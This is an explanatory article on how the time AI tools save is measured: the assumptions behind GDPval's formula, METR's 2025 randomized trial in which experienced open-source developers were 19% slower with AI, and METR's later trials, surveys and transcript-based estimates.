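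The formula also assumes that a second draft is as likely to succeed as the first. This would be reasonable if GPT-5 had a 39% chance on every task, but it does far better on some tasks than others. Suppose it succeeds 78% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, which still averages 39%. Allowing up to three tries then takes about 148 minutes per task on the first half and 745 on the second, where the person reads three useless drafts and then does the work. The overall average is 446 minutes, longer than working alone.

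In this example, even a second try loses time. GPT-5 can't do most of the tasks on which its first draft failed, so a second draft has only a 14% chance of success, half the break-even rate. The task takes an average of 360 minutes with one try, 395 with two and 446 with three.

This split is extreme, but if the times are the same for every task, any variation in win rate between tasks makes repeated tries slower than the average suggests. Patwardhan and colleagues write their equations with a separate win rate for each task, and they had nine comparisons per task to estimate it from. But their published ratios follow from the overall averages.

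Averages can mislead even with one try, because GPT-5 did worse on longer tasks. Suppose half the tasks take 104 minutes and half take 704, with win rates of 50% and 28%. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but most of the failures are on the long tasks. One try then takes 393 minutes on average instead of 360, which reduces the saving from 44 minutes to 11.

GDPval argues that its formula understates the time models save. According to a footnote, the win rate probably rises with each try because the professional changes the prompt to fix the errors, and review gets faster as the professional becomes familiar with the task. Both effects seem likely. In the example with two kinds of task, a second try would roughly break even on time if the second review took half as long as the first. But GDPval measured neither effect, because its models never received feedback on a draft.

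### Errors that the reviewer misses

The formula assumes that the person recognises every draft that isn't good enough. GDPval's graders agreed with each other only about 71% of the time, even though they had the expert's version to compare with, which someone using AI at work doesn't have.

A careless reviewer makes the AI look faster. If the reviewer misses one failure in five, they redo fewer tasks, so the average time with GPT-5 falls from 360 to 311 minutes and the ratio rises from 1.12 to 1.30. But about one deliverable in eight now goes out when it should have been redone. Some of the time saved is lost later, when a client finds the mistake, and the formula doesn't count that loss.

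Better models could make this worse if their mistakes are harder to see. In a test described in The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, weaker models missed files or produced unusable results, while stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader would notice only by combining several sources. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a freelance architecture project in which GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building. The 3D model it made was flawed, but a client who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work.

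### Failed drafts and unreviewed human work

Another assumption counts against the AI. Patwardhan and colleagues call their method "try 1 time, then fix it", but their formula adds the full 404 minutes after a failure, as if the person had deleted the draft and started again. If fixing a failed draft took half as long as starting again, the average with GPT-5 would be 237 minutes and the ratio 1.7. Fixing isn't always quicker, though, because the person may have to find out what is wrong with the draft before they can use any of it.

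The formula also counts a draft as a failure whenever graders preferred the expert's version, even if the draft was usable. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing drafts, only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the person redid only that share of the losing drafts, the average would be about 185 minutes and the ratio 2.2. They would save more time by accepting work that is often weaker than their own, which may be fine for an internal summary but not for a court filing.

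The formula includes no time for reviewing human work. The GDPval paper acknowledges that professionals normally check their own work or have a supervisor check it, and that the human deliverable might also be unsatisfactory. If checking the expert's work also takes 109 minutes, working alone takes 513 minutes and trying GPT-5 first takes 426, which raises the ratio to 1.20 and lowers the break-even win rate to 22%. But this assumes that reviewing the AI's draft replaces the supervisor's check. If the supervisor reads the final version in either case, the expert still saves 44 minutes, and the ratio is 1.09, slightly below the formula's original result.

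### Times that experts reported themselves

The experts estimated how long their own tasks took. Others in the same occupation checked the estimates and corrected errors, but nobody timed the work, unlike in METR's 2025 trial with experienced developers. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates could be too high or too low.

Software recorded the review times, so an error in the experts' estimates of H has no matching error in R. The formula therefore overstates the time saved if the experts overestimated H, and understates it if they underestimated. GPT-5's saving disappears if the tasks really take 291 minutes on average, 28% less than the reported 404. A summary table in the GDPval preprint gives a longer average for the same 220 tasks, 9.49 hours instead of 6.7 (404 minutes), and the preprint doesn't explain the difference. With the longer time, GPT-5's ratio would be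 1.24.

The review time could also be too high or too low. Graders had to read at least two deliverables to compare them, which takes longer than reading one. But they only had to choose the better one, while someone about to sign a report may need to check every number in it.

The formula leaves out the time spent writing the request and collecting the files, which favours the AI. GDPval's requests went through several rounds of review before any model saw them. Some of this preparation would be necessary anyway, but with GPT-5, an extra 44 minutes per task would cancel the saving. In the GPT-5.5 illustration, cancelling the saving would take nearly four extra hours, so that estimate is much less sensitive to errors in the times.

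### Rare, expensive errors

The calculation assumes that every failure adds only the time needed to redo the task. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't capture the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be far higher in some fields.

Catastrophic failures made up nearly 2% of GPT-5's deliverables in GDPval. If reviewers catch nine out of ten of these, about one deliverable in 550 causes serious harm. GPT-5 saves $54 per task, so by this rough estimate the savings disappear if the uncaught failures cost about $30,000 each on average, as a wrong diagnosis easily could. The true threshold is higher because professionals also make catastrophic mistakes, and only the AI's additional ones should count against it.

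## METR's 2025 trial with experienced developers

Becker and colleagues timed people doing real work with and without AI, whereas GDPval estimated time saved with a formula. In the first half of 2025, 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on software they already helped to maintain, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to save them time, and after finishing they still thought it had.

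### From a to-do list to a coin flip

The participants develop open-source software, which anyone can read, copy and propose changes to. Becker and colleagues looked for regular contributors to large, popular repositories, where projects keep their code, through their own contacts, online forums and GitHub, a website that hosts such projects. The 16 developers had worked on their repositories for five years on average. Their projects included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and GHC, which turns Haskell programs into instructions a computer can run. The average repository was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. Developers earned $150 an hour for taking part.

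Each developer began by listing issues (tasks such as fixing a bug or adding a feature) that they wanted to work on in the project anyway. In one issue, from the JavaScript library stdlib, a tool for splitting text into sentences split "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into three, one for each exclamation mark.

Before learning whether they could use AI, developers forecast how long each issue would take with and without it. For the birthday bug, the forecasts were 45 minutes with AI and one hour without.

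The researchers then simulated a fair coin flip for each issue to decide whether the developer could use AI. If AI was allowed, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Otherwise they had to work without generative AI, though they could still use search engines. The birthday bug was assigned to the group without AI.

When developers were allowed to use AI, most chose Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can search and edit files, run commands and try to correct its own errors. Becker and colleagues gave the developers subscriptions and a short training session.

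Developers worked on the issues in any order they liked and usually recorded their screens. They submitted each finished change as a pull request, a proposal that another developer normally reviews before the change becomes part of the software. They then reported how long they had actively worked before the review and how long they spent on changes the reviewer asked for. Both counted toward the total time, but waiting for the reviewer did not. The birthday bug took 24 minutes and needed no more work after review.

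Counting the time spent on corrections after review matters because a developer might use AI to submit weak code quickly and then spend longer repairing it. Work after review averaged 15 minutes with AI allowed and nine minutes without, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Why the issues came first

Earlier studies of AI in real software projects often counted lines of code or pull requests, which can both rise without anybody getting more done. AI may write 80 lines where a person would have written 50, and a developer may split what used to be one pull request into three. In this trial, the developers settled the list of issues before the coin flips, so AI couldn't change the number of tasks, and developers couldn't save easy bugs for when they had to work without AI.

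Other researchers had given every developer the same invented task. In a trial by Peng and colleagues that Becker and colleagues discuss, developers had to write a very basic web server that passed several tests, and those with AI were 56% faster. A model's training data probably contains many such servers, but it is much less likely to contain the fix for a new bug in a compiler.

The 19% slowdown is the effect of being allowed to use AI rather than of using it, because the trial randomized only permission. Developers sent no request to a model in about 16% of the usable recordings of issues where AI was allowed, and a developer used AI in three of the 54 labelled recordings of issues where it was not allowed.

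AI use differed between the two groups by about 78 percentage points, so dividing 19% by 0.78 gives a slowdown of roughly 24% from using AI. This correction is rough because the recordings cover only some of the issues and the 16% ignores AI autocomplete (code suggestions that appear as the developer types), which developers used on the vast majority of issues where they could.

### A raw gap of 34% and an estimate of 19%

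Becker and colleagues wanted to estimate the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time without AI, minus 1. A value of 0 means allowing AI makes no difference, 1 means issues take twice as long, and −0.5 means they take half as long.

Comparing the observed averages, the simplest estimate, shows that issues took 34% longer with AI allowed. But part of that difference arose because the issues assigned to the AI group by coin flip were slightly harder. Before the flips, developers had forecast that these issues would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. A difference of this size often occurs by chance.

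The researchers corrected for this with a regression, which in effect compares issues that had similar forecasts:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error.

T is the time the issue took, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. δ describes how strongly actual times rise with forecasts, α sets the general level, and β is the difference in log time between issues with and without AI allowed, given the same forecast. Because the model uses logarithms, equal percentage differences count equally, so a ten-minute issue that takes 12 minutes counts as much as a five-hour issue that takes six hours. The researchers converted β to a percentage by calculating e^β − 1. Their estimate of β is about 0.17, which means issues took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

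The forecasts for the AI group were about 9% higher, and dividing 1.34 by 1.09 leaves a slowdown of roughly 23%. Harder issues therefore seem to explain most of the difference between 34% and 19%. The rest may come from the logarithms, which reduce the influence of a few very long issues. Adjusting for the forecasts can't accidentally remove a real effect of AI, because developers made them before they knew the result of the coin flip.

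The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% slowdown to a 39% slowdown, according to METR (2026), so AI may have barely affected the developers or made their work take over a third longer. Becker and colleagues also calculated the uncertainty in other ways, and most gave similar intervals. One method, which also accounted for the chance of sampling different developers, gave a somewhat wider interval. That interval may include no slowdown, since the main one begins at 2%.

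### One task as forecast, remembered and measured

Suppose an issue takes a developer 100 minutes without AI. The table shows how long it would take with AI allowed, according to each group's average forecast or estimate and according to the trial.

| Basis | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 |
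| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developer expects to save 24 minutes, loses 19, and later remembers saving 20.

The outside forecasts came from 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies. Becker and colleagues gave them a detailed description of the trial, including the repositories and the developers' experience with AI tools, and offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate forecast. The experts' forecasts were further off than the developers'.

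Issues that the developers expected to take longer generally did, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. The developers also had some idea of where AI would help, though they overestimated how much. They were not slower with AI on issues where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank.

The developers' estimates after the study are harder to interpret. Each developer gave a single number in an exit survey, in some cases weeks after their last issue. Nobody did the same issue twice, so developers who used Cursor on an issue had to guess how long it would have taken without it. Someone who watches an agent write 50 lines in a few seconds may remember that more clearly than the half-hour they spent correcting the code.

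### Where the time went

To find out how developers spent their time, Becker and colleagues had people label the activities in 128 screen recordings to within about ten seconds. They then excluded recordings that had technical faults, showed forbidden AI use, or differed in length from the developer's reported time by more than 20%. That left 74 recordings, or 84 hours of work.

When developers were allowed to use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for the AI. They also spent time writing prompts, and their screens were idle somewhat more often.

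If those shares applied to the 119-minute task, reviewing and cleaning would take about 11 minutes and waiting about five. Neither alone would account for the extra 19 minutes, which seem to come from several activities that together took longer than the coding and reading they replaced. However, the labellers started with the shorter recordings, and developers often didn't record small changes after a review, so the shares may differ for long issues.

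Some of the idle time may have come from waiting. One developer said he "spends time on Twitter" while the AI works. Another never waited more than about 20 seconds.

### Five likely causes

Becker and colleagues considered 21 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown. They judged that five probably contributed and six probably didn't, and that the evidence on the other ten was unclear.

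The researchers warn against relying on any one of these judgements, because the trial was too small to compare groups of issues reliably. Even with all 246 issues, the confidence interval is 37 percentage points wide. If they split the issues into two equal groups, the interval for the difference between them would be about twice as wide, so even a 30-point difference could be due to chance. Splitting the data in more ways would also make them more likely to find a large difference by chance.

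Over-optimism about AI is one of the five likely causes of the slowdown, and it helps explain how being allowed to use AI could make developers slower. They were free to ignore the AI, so a developer who knew exactly when it saved time would have lost nothing by having it available. But developers who believed it was saving them 20% of their time had no reason to stop using it.

The developers also knew their code very well. For about half the issues, they had rated their experience with that type of task and how much documentation they would need. AI slowed them down more on familiar work and on issues they could do from memory. One developer who was new to Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes, thought AI had saved him three hours. But another said of a specialised part of a codebase that he maintained himself, "there is no way agent mode can do better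 than me."

The size and complexity of the repositories probably contributed to the slowdown. Developers described the AI editing unrelated parts of a file or making changes elsewhere that they had to find and undo. The trial included no small repositories, so the evidence comes from these reports and from comparison with earlier trials on small, new projects.

The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and all of them said they had to modify AI-generated code. Three-quarters read every line, and 56% often made major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then deleted the result and wrote the code himself. That hour still counts towards the issue's time.

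Finally, much of what the developers knew about their projects wasn't written down. One explained that a line of code might look unnecessary but had to stay because of an odd case of compatibility with older versions. The AI lacked this information, and explaining every such detail in a prompt would take a long time. GDPval left out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, but they are part of ordinary work in a ten-year-old codebase. This may help explain why models that produced respectable deliverables for GDPval could still slow these developers down.

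### Explanations with less support

Developers may have done more work on an issue when they had AI. The list of issues was fixed in advance, but how thoroughly developers completed each one could vary. Developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time when AI was allowed, though the difference could be due to chance, and some of the code may have been longer without doing more. One developer said that without AI he would probably have done less to perfect his project's Python tools. If the extra code was valuable, the 19% slowdown overstates the loss. But developers who said that AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others, which counts against this explanation.

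Other developers may have accepted a slower method because it was easier. One said that issues felt like less effort with AI, while another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% continued to use Cursor. A tired programmer might reasonably choose 119 minutes of pleasant work over 100 minutes of tedious work, but the trial would record only the extra time.

The participants also knew that they were in a study of AI, and several said that this had sometimes led them to use it too much. Those who said they had experimented with AI or used it as much as possible had a larger estimated slowdown than those who had worked normally, but the difference was too uncertain to show whether overuse contributed to the slowdown. The order of work could also have affected the result, because developers chose it after the coin flips and could have done the issues without AI while they were fresh. None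 reported doing so, but the researchers couldn't rule it out.

Becker and colleagues listed 20 factors in the first version of their paper and later added the possibility that heavy users of AI had stayed away from the trial. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that he would be unlikely to join another such study because he didn't want to give up AI for half his work. The problem became much more serious when METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools.

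The evidence against some other explanations is better. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still had a 24% slowdown, so the result doesn't depend on those who switched to Cursor for AI issues and might have been slowed by an unfamiliar editor. Developers left seven issues without AI and six with AI unfinished because they ran out of time or failed to return to them, but those who finished everything had a 21% slowdown. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 issues, most often because they were too hard, and the researchers found no sign that the random assignment had influenced those decisions.

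### Sixteen people

The trial had only 16 developers. One completed 28 issues and another only two, while the five most active completed 112 of the 246. If AI suited those five or their projects unusually badly, the average would be misleading.

Becker and colleagues checked whether a few unusually slow developers could have produced the result. They found a similar slowdown when they allowed each developer to have a different general level of speed. Calculating the confidence interval to allow for similarities among one developer's issues also changed little. These checks make that explanation less likely, but the 16 volunteers are still not a representative sample of programmers, and the researchers never claimed they were.

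Twelve of the 16 developers were slower with AI, and four were faster. The average developer completed only about 15 issues, which makes the estimates for individuals very imprecise, so these results don't show that the four had learned to use AI properly. A rough calculation from the width of the trial's confidence interval suggests that if AI slowed every developer down by exactly 19%, about five of the 16 would still look faster by chance. The trial therefore gives little evidence that AI affected some developers differently from others, though it may well have.

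Quentin Anthony was one of the four, and The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) reports that AI cut his time by 38%. Anthony thinks developers lose time because a model often seems close to a solution and they keep trying to get it there. His explanation fits the story of the developer who spent an hour on code he later deleted. Anthony limits how long he spends with a model, starts new chats often and chooses different models for different jobs. He also avoids AI for some kinds of low-level programming, where he finds it weak. His 38% figure is too imprecise to show that these methods work.

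Philipp Burckhardt gives a less confident account in *Using AI in the development of stdlib*, under the subtitle "Feeling fast, but working slow?" He had been using language models since 2020, when he got early access to OpenAI's. Fortune quotes him as saying he likes to believe his productivity didn't suffer, but that AI might even have "hampered my efforts".

### Practice with Cursor

Burckhardt's long experience with language models was unusual, but nearly all the developers had used tools such as ChatGPT before, though only 44% had used Cursor. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, suggested on his blog that the trial had mainly measured developers who were still learning to work with an agent. They would have lost time while learning, but might later have saved time.

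Nate Rush, replying on behalf of Becker and colleagues, pointed out that some earlier trials had found speed-ups among developers who had no more experience with their tools than these developers had. Before the results came out, outside reviewers had worried only about experience with prompting, which most of the developers had. Cursor also closely resembles an editor that most of the developers already used. The expert forecasters knew about the lack of Cursor experience and still predicted large time savings.

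This reply makes it unlikely that inexperience alone explains why the result differs from earlier ones, though practice may still help. A beginner may get a good web server from an AI on the first day but need months to learn which changes the AI can safely make to a million-line codebase.

The trial provides only limited evidence on whether practice with AI tools reduces the slowdown. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Leaving out up to the first eight issues each developer did with AI also made little difference, so a few hours of practice don't seem to matter much.

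The effect of long practice is less clear. In the paper, the only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was about 25% faster with AI, which some readers took as evidence for the learning curve. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. He had been slower with AI, and including him brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero.

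Rush accepted that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours, but he pointed out that this is hard to test because developers who use AI constantly may get worse at working without it. That would increase the measured speed-up even if they were no better at using AI. A trial of very experienced AI users would need some other way to find out how fast they used to work without it, such as records from before they adopted the tools.

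### Short issues in old codebases

The trial studied developers who knew a large codebase well and had to meet high standards, a common situation in established software companies. Becker and colleagues say the results may not apply to other kinds of programming. A developer who starts a new project or joins an unfamiliar one has less project knowledge that the AI lacks, and can learn more from the AI. The researchers consider a substantial speed-up in those settings consistent with their findings.

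The researchers asked developers to break large jobs into issues of two hours or less where possible. Some took longer, and the average was two hours. Developers said the issues were typical of their projects but on the smaller side. The issues excluded design discussions and reviews of other people's code.

It isn't obvious which way this selection biases the result. AI models generally do better on short, well-defined tasks, so it could have made AI look more useful than usual. But a maintainer who knows where a bug is can also fix it quickly. The birthday bug took 24 minutes without AI. Ten minutes spent explaining the problem to a model would be hard to make up on a job that short, but would hardly matter on one lasting several days.

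### Reported hours and paid hours

Self-reported time is a weakness of the study, but it would bias the result only if developers reported time differently when they used AI. The researchers calculated the effect of AI by comparing the times developers logged for each issue, so the result didn't depend on the developers' own estimates of that effect, which were badly wrong.

The screen recordings make this unlikely. For the recorded issues, the slowdown is 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by reported times. This is strong evidence for those issues, but it can't reveal reporting errors on unrecorded issues.

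A smaller problem was that 27 issues had not been reviewed by the end of the study, so nobody knew how long any corrections would take. Becker and colleagues assigned each one the average correction time for its group, with or without AI. They then tested two extreme assumptions by adding an hour of corrections to each unreviewed issue in one group and none to those in the other, and vice versa. The slowdown ranged from 14% to 23%, so these issues can't account for it.

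Developers also earned $150 for each hour they worked, which gave them no financial reason to hurry. The pay was the same with and without AI, so a relaxed pace in both conditions would not create a slowdown. Hourly pay could contribute to a slowdown if it made developers more willing to keep experimenting with an AI that wasn't helping. Paying a bonus for each finished issue would have discouraged this, but the researchers feared that developers would then split up their work or lower their standards.

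### A finding about early-2025 tools

Developers did most of the work in February and March 2025. In the usable recordings with AI allowed, they used a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on more than half the issues and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about a quarter. These were among the best models available at the time, so outdated models don't explain the slowdown. Becker and colleagues left open the possibility that better tools would speed up the same developers on the same projects. By February 2026, METR thought it likely that AI was helping developers more than it had a year earlier, though its new data gave only weak evidence of how much.

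The finding that developers overestimated AI's benefit depends less on the exact size of the slowdown. METR, describing how it had presented the results, called this a "much more robust" conclusion than the claim that AI slows developers down. The developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, while the confidence interval for the measured effect starts at 2% slower. Even if the true effect was zero, they had overestimated the benefit by 20 percentage points.

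METR considered putting this gap in the title of its main graph instead of the slowdown, partly because it expected people to misread the slowdown as a claim about AI in general. It decided against this because it trusted the measurement and worried that its own expectations about AI might be wrong. It therefore stated in the title that AI slowed developers down, and added details about the developers and their projects to limit what readers would infer.

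METR also expects the gap between perceived and actual time savings to apply in more settings than the 19% slowdown does. For example, a software company that surveyed these 16 developers would have concluded that AI was saving a fifth of their time. Newer tools may now save that much, but developers' belief that they do would be weak evidence, since the developers in the trial believed the same thing in 2025 when AI was slowing them down.

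## METR's attempts to repeat the trial with newer tools

In August 2025, METR began a second trial to find out whether newer tools had changed the result. Open-source developers were increasingly using coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can work through a programming task with little help. Six months later, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, announced that the new data did not reliably show how much AI was helping, because METR was struggling to recruit and keep developers who would do half their tasks without AI.

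### Small speed-ups with wide margins

The trial collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The 47 new recruits came from more varied projects, some of them small or recently started. As before, METR randomly assigned whether developers could use AI for each task they submitted.

METR published these estimates, in which a minus sign means that tasks took less time when AI was allowed:

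| Group | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take a returning developer 82 minutes with it, compared with 119 in the first trial. A new recruit would need 96 minutes. Both new confidence intervals include zero effect, so AI may have made no difference to the tasks in the trial. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, though the new recruits' smaller speed-up is slightly surprising because METR had thought AI might help more on small, new projects.

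METR's view that AI was helping more than a year earlier therefore rests largely on conversations with the participants.

### Developers who wanted to keep their AI

A growing share of developers told METR that they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. One participant in the first trial was "torn" when METR asked for help again, because they wanted to provide new data but liked using AI. If the developers who expect AI to help them most decline to take part, and they are even partly right, the trial underestimates the average speed-up.

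METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusal more common. It concluded from its interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI mattered more. However, the pay and the tools changed at the same time, so the trial can't show how many developers would have stayed for $150.

Other developers took part but kept some of their work out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR doesn't report what share of tasks was withheld. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. If one of these tasks had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, the developer would have earned $900 for the 18 extra hours, compared with $2,700 at the old rate.

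A small example shows how much this can hide. Suppose a developer has ten tasks to do:

| Tasks | Minutes each without AI | Minutes each with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 routine tasks | 100 | 96 |
| 2 large tasks | 600 | 60 |

The developer's ten tasks would take 2,000 minutes without AI and 888 with it, a speed-up of 56%. But she is unwilling to spend ten hours doing a large task without AI, so she submits only the routine ones, and the measured speed-up is 4%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it only makes the two groups comparable among the tasks she submits. Adding a thousand more routine tasks would make the 4% estimate more precise but no closer to 56%.

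The size of the hidden effect also depends on how researchers average it. If she submitted all ten tasks, the regression from the first trial would give a speed-up of about 39%, because it gives the two large tasks less weight than they have in her total hours.

METR thinks that these selection effects involve only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, and that its estimates are probably lower bounds. This assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up, but in the first trial they knew this only to some extent. If the large tasks in the example would really take 540 minutes with AI, the speed-up over all ten tasks would be only about 8%.

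### What the submitted tasks suggest about the missing ones

An outside analyst used data released by METR to look for differences between tasks and between developers. The analyst estimated that AI sped up work by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that it would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the other tasks. The estimated speed-up for the developer who gained most was 25%.

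The analyst then assumed that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and that the missing ones would have resembled those with the largest speed-ups. This raised the estimated overall speed-up to about 20%. The method can't correct for selection, because AI may have sped up the tasks nobody submitted far more than any in the data. But even generous assumptions based on the observed tasks don't produce a twofold speed-up. If AI did double developers' speed, most of the gain came on work unlike the tasks they submitted.

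The analyst chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimenting, partly because it gave a larger difference between tasks, and didn't estimate the uncertainty. The gap between 12% and 5% could therefore be due to chance. Saving an hour is possible only on a task that takes more than an hour, so some of the gap may also reflect task length.

### Unfinished tasks and agents in parallel

Some distortions arose after the coin flip. Developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. In the ten-task example, suppose the developer submits every task, and each group gets four routine tasks and one large one. If she finishes everything, the tasks average 200 minutes without AI and 89 with it. If she abandons the large task assigned without AI, the average without AI falls to 100 minutes, and comparing the averages gives a speed-up of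 11% instead of 56%.

Agents also made it hard to measure how long a task took. Suppose a bug would take a developer 50 minutes to fix by hand. He asks an agent to fix it, works on something unrelated for 40 minutes while it runs, and then spends 15 minutes checking the result. If he reports 15 minutes, the task appears to take 70% less time with AI, but if he reports 55, it appears to take 10% more. METR believes the reported times are unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

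Some developers also said that when they had agents, they attempted different kinds of tasks that suited AI better. Others said that the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they had AI. METR judged all of these problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks.

One possible remedy is to assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but those facing weeks without AI would be more likely to refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise. METR also considered shorter trials with higher pay. In 2026, its researchers tried three methods that didn't require anyone to give up AI.

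### Estimating time from transcripts

Amy Deng of METR used records of work that people had already done. She collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of METR's technical staff, all from January 2026. For each person and day she calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI.

Deng calculated the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was running several sessions. For the time without AI, GPT-4o summarised what the agent had done, and GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful parts. She told GPT-5 to leave out failed work, abandoned requests, time spent setting up agents and trivial bugs that the agent introduced. Someone who typed messages in 12 windows (two hours)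 and produced what GPT-5 estimated to be eight hours' work would have a factor of 4.

The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. Deng treats these as soft upper bounds on how much AI raised each person's productivity, and expects the true gains to be substantially lower.

The time-savings factor may be too high, partly because GPT-5 may overestimate how long the work would take without AI. Deng compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 estimates by staff, most of whom were judging their own sessions. The two typically differed by a factor of two to three, and GPT-5's was usually higher. If GPT-5 estimates eight hours for work that would have taken the engineer four, a factor of 4 should be 2. The measured time with AI may also be too low, because half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing isn't counted.

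People also use agents on tasks they expect agents to do well. Deng gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding, which AI makes four times faster, and four hours in meetings, which AI doesn't shorten. Without AI, the same day's work would have taken 20 hours instead of eight, so the overall speedup is 2.5-fold.

The largest problem may be that AI changes which tasks people do. One staff member said they wouldn't have done 3.5 of eight pull requests in Deng's sample without AI. Those 3.5 would have taken about 47% of the time needed to do all eight by hand. METR later separated three quantities that can differ greatly: the speed-up on the tasks people did before they had AI, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten. That is a tenfold speed-up, but if the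 dashboard is worth only two hours of her usual work, AI has only doubled the value of that hour.

The person with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Deng suspects that working on several tasks in parallel can increase the time saved, and that METR's first trial may have missed such gains because developers did one issue at a time. But the pattern comes from seven colleagues in one month, and the extra tasks may have been less valuable.

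### Asking 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked about both speed and value because it expected AI to increase speed more than value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On the three questions about value, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised the value of their work to between 1.4 and 2 times what it would have been without AI.

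For two of these questions, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and what fraction of that value they would have produced in one month without AI. The two answers should match, since someone who would need two months would produce half as much in one. They often didn't, so at least some respondents were unsure how much AI was helping them.

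METR's own staff reported the smallest increase in value of any group. The researchers weakly favor the explanation that their colleagues lowered their answers because they knew about the first trial, in which developers overestimated how much AI helped them. The staff may also have overcorrected, or their work may have suited AI less well. Under any of these explanations, they could have benefited as much from AI as the other groups would on the same tasks.

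The researchers also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the value questions. They could see public results from two of them and were confident that both had overstated the gain.

The respondents weren't a representative sample either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each, which may have attracted some people without strong feelings about AI. Half of the sample regularly used Claude Code.

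The median respondent thought in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Developers in METR's first trial were taking longer with AI at that time, but the respondents were different people doing different work, so both results could be correct.

The first trial allows a rough correction to the survey's figure for speed. Developers in that trial recalled spending about 80 minutes on work that had taken 119, so they overestimated their speed with AI by about half. If the survey's respondents made the same proportional error, the threefold speedup they reported would really be about twofold. There is no good reason to expect exactly the same error a year later with different tools, so the correction mainly shows that the real gain can be much smaller than the reported one and still be large.

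### Two models and one script

In November 2026, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud tried another design, described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). They gave every participant the same task, which was to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing AI model to a particular use. They randomly assigned each participant to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. Each participant had eight hours of active working time.

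Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

This design avoids the refusals that undermined the second trial, because everybody gets a capable AI model. Participants also can't withhold the tasks that suit AI best, because the researchers choose the task. All participants are trying to improve the same script, so nobody can get a higher speed-up by switching to easier or less valuable work.

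However, the pilot had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much faster either model makes people than they would be alone. A speed-up of 1.8 over Opus 4.6 could mean that people with Fable 5 work 3.6 times as fast as people without AI, if Opus 4.6 doubles their speed, or 1.8 times as fast, if Opus 4.6 makes no difference. It could also mean that they work slightly slower than people without AI, if Opus 4.6 halves their speed, though that is unlikely.

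The 1.8 also describes the time needed to reach one level of performance, and the final results may not differ much. Suppose the people with Opus 4.6 cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 20 over eight hours. Those with Fable 5 reach 20 minutes after 4.4 hours, but by then they have made all the easy improvements, so after eight hours their scripts take 18 minutes, only 10% less.

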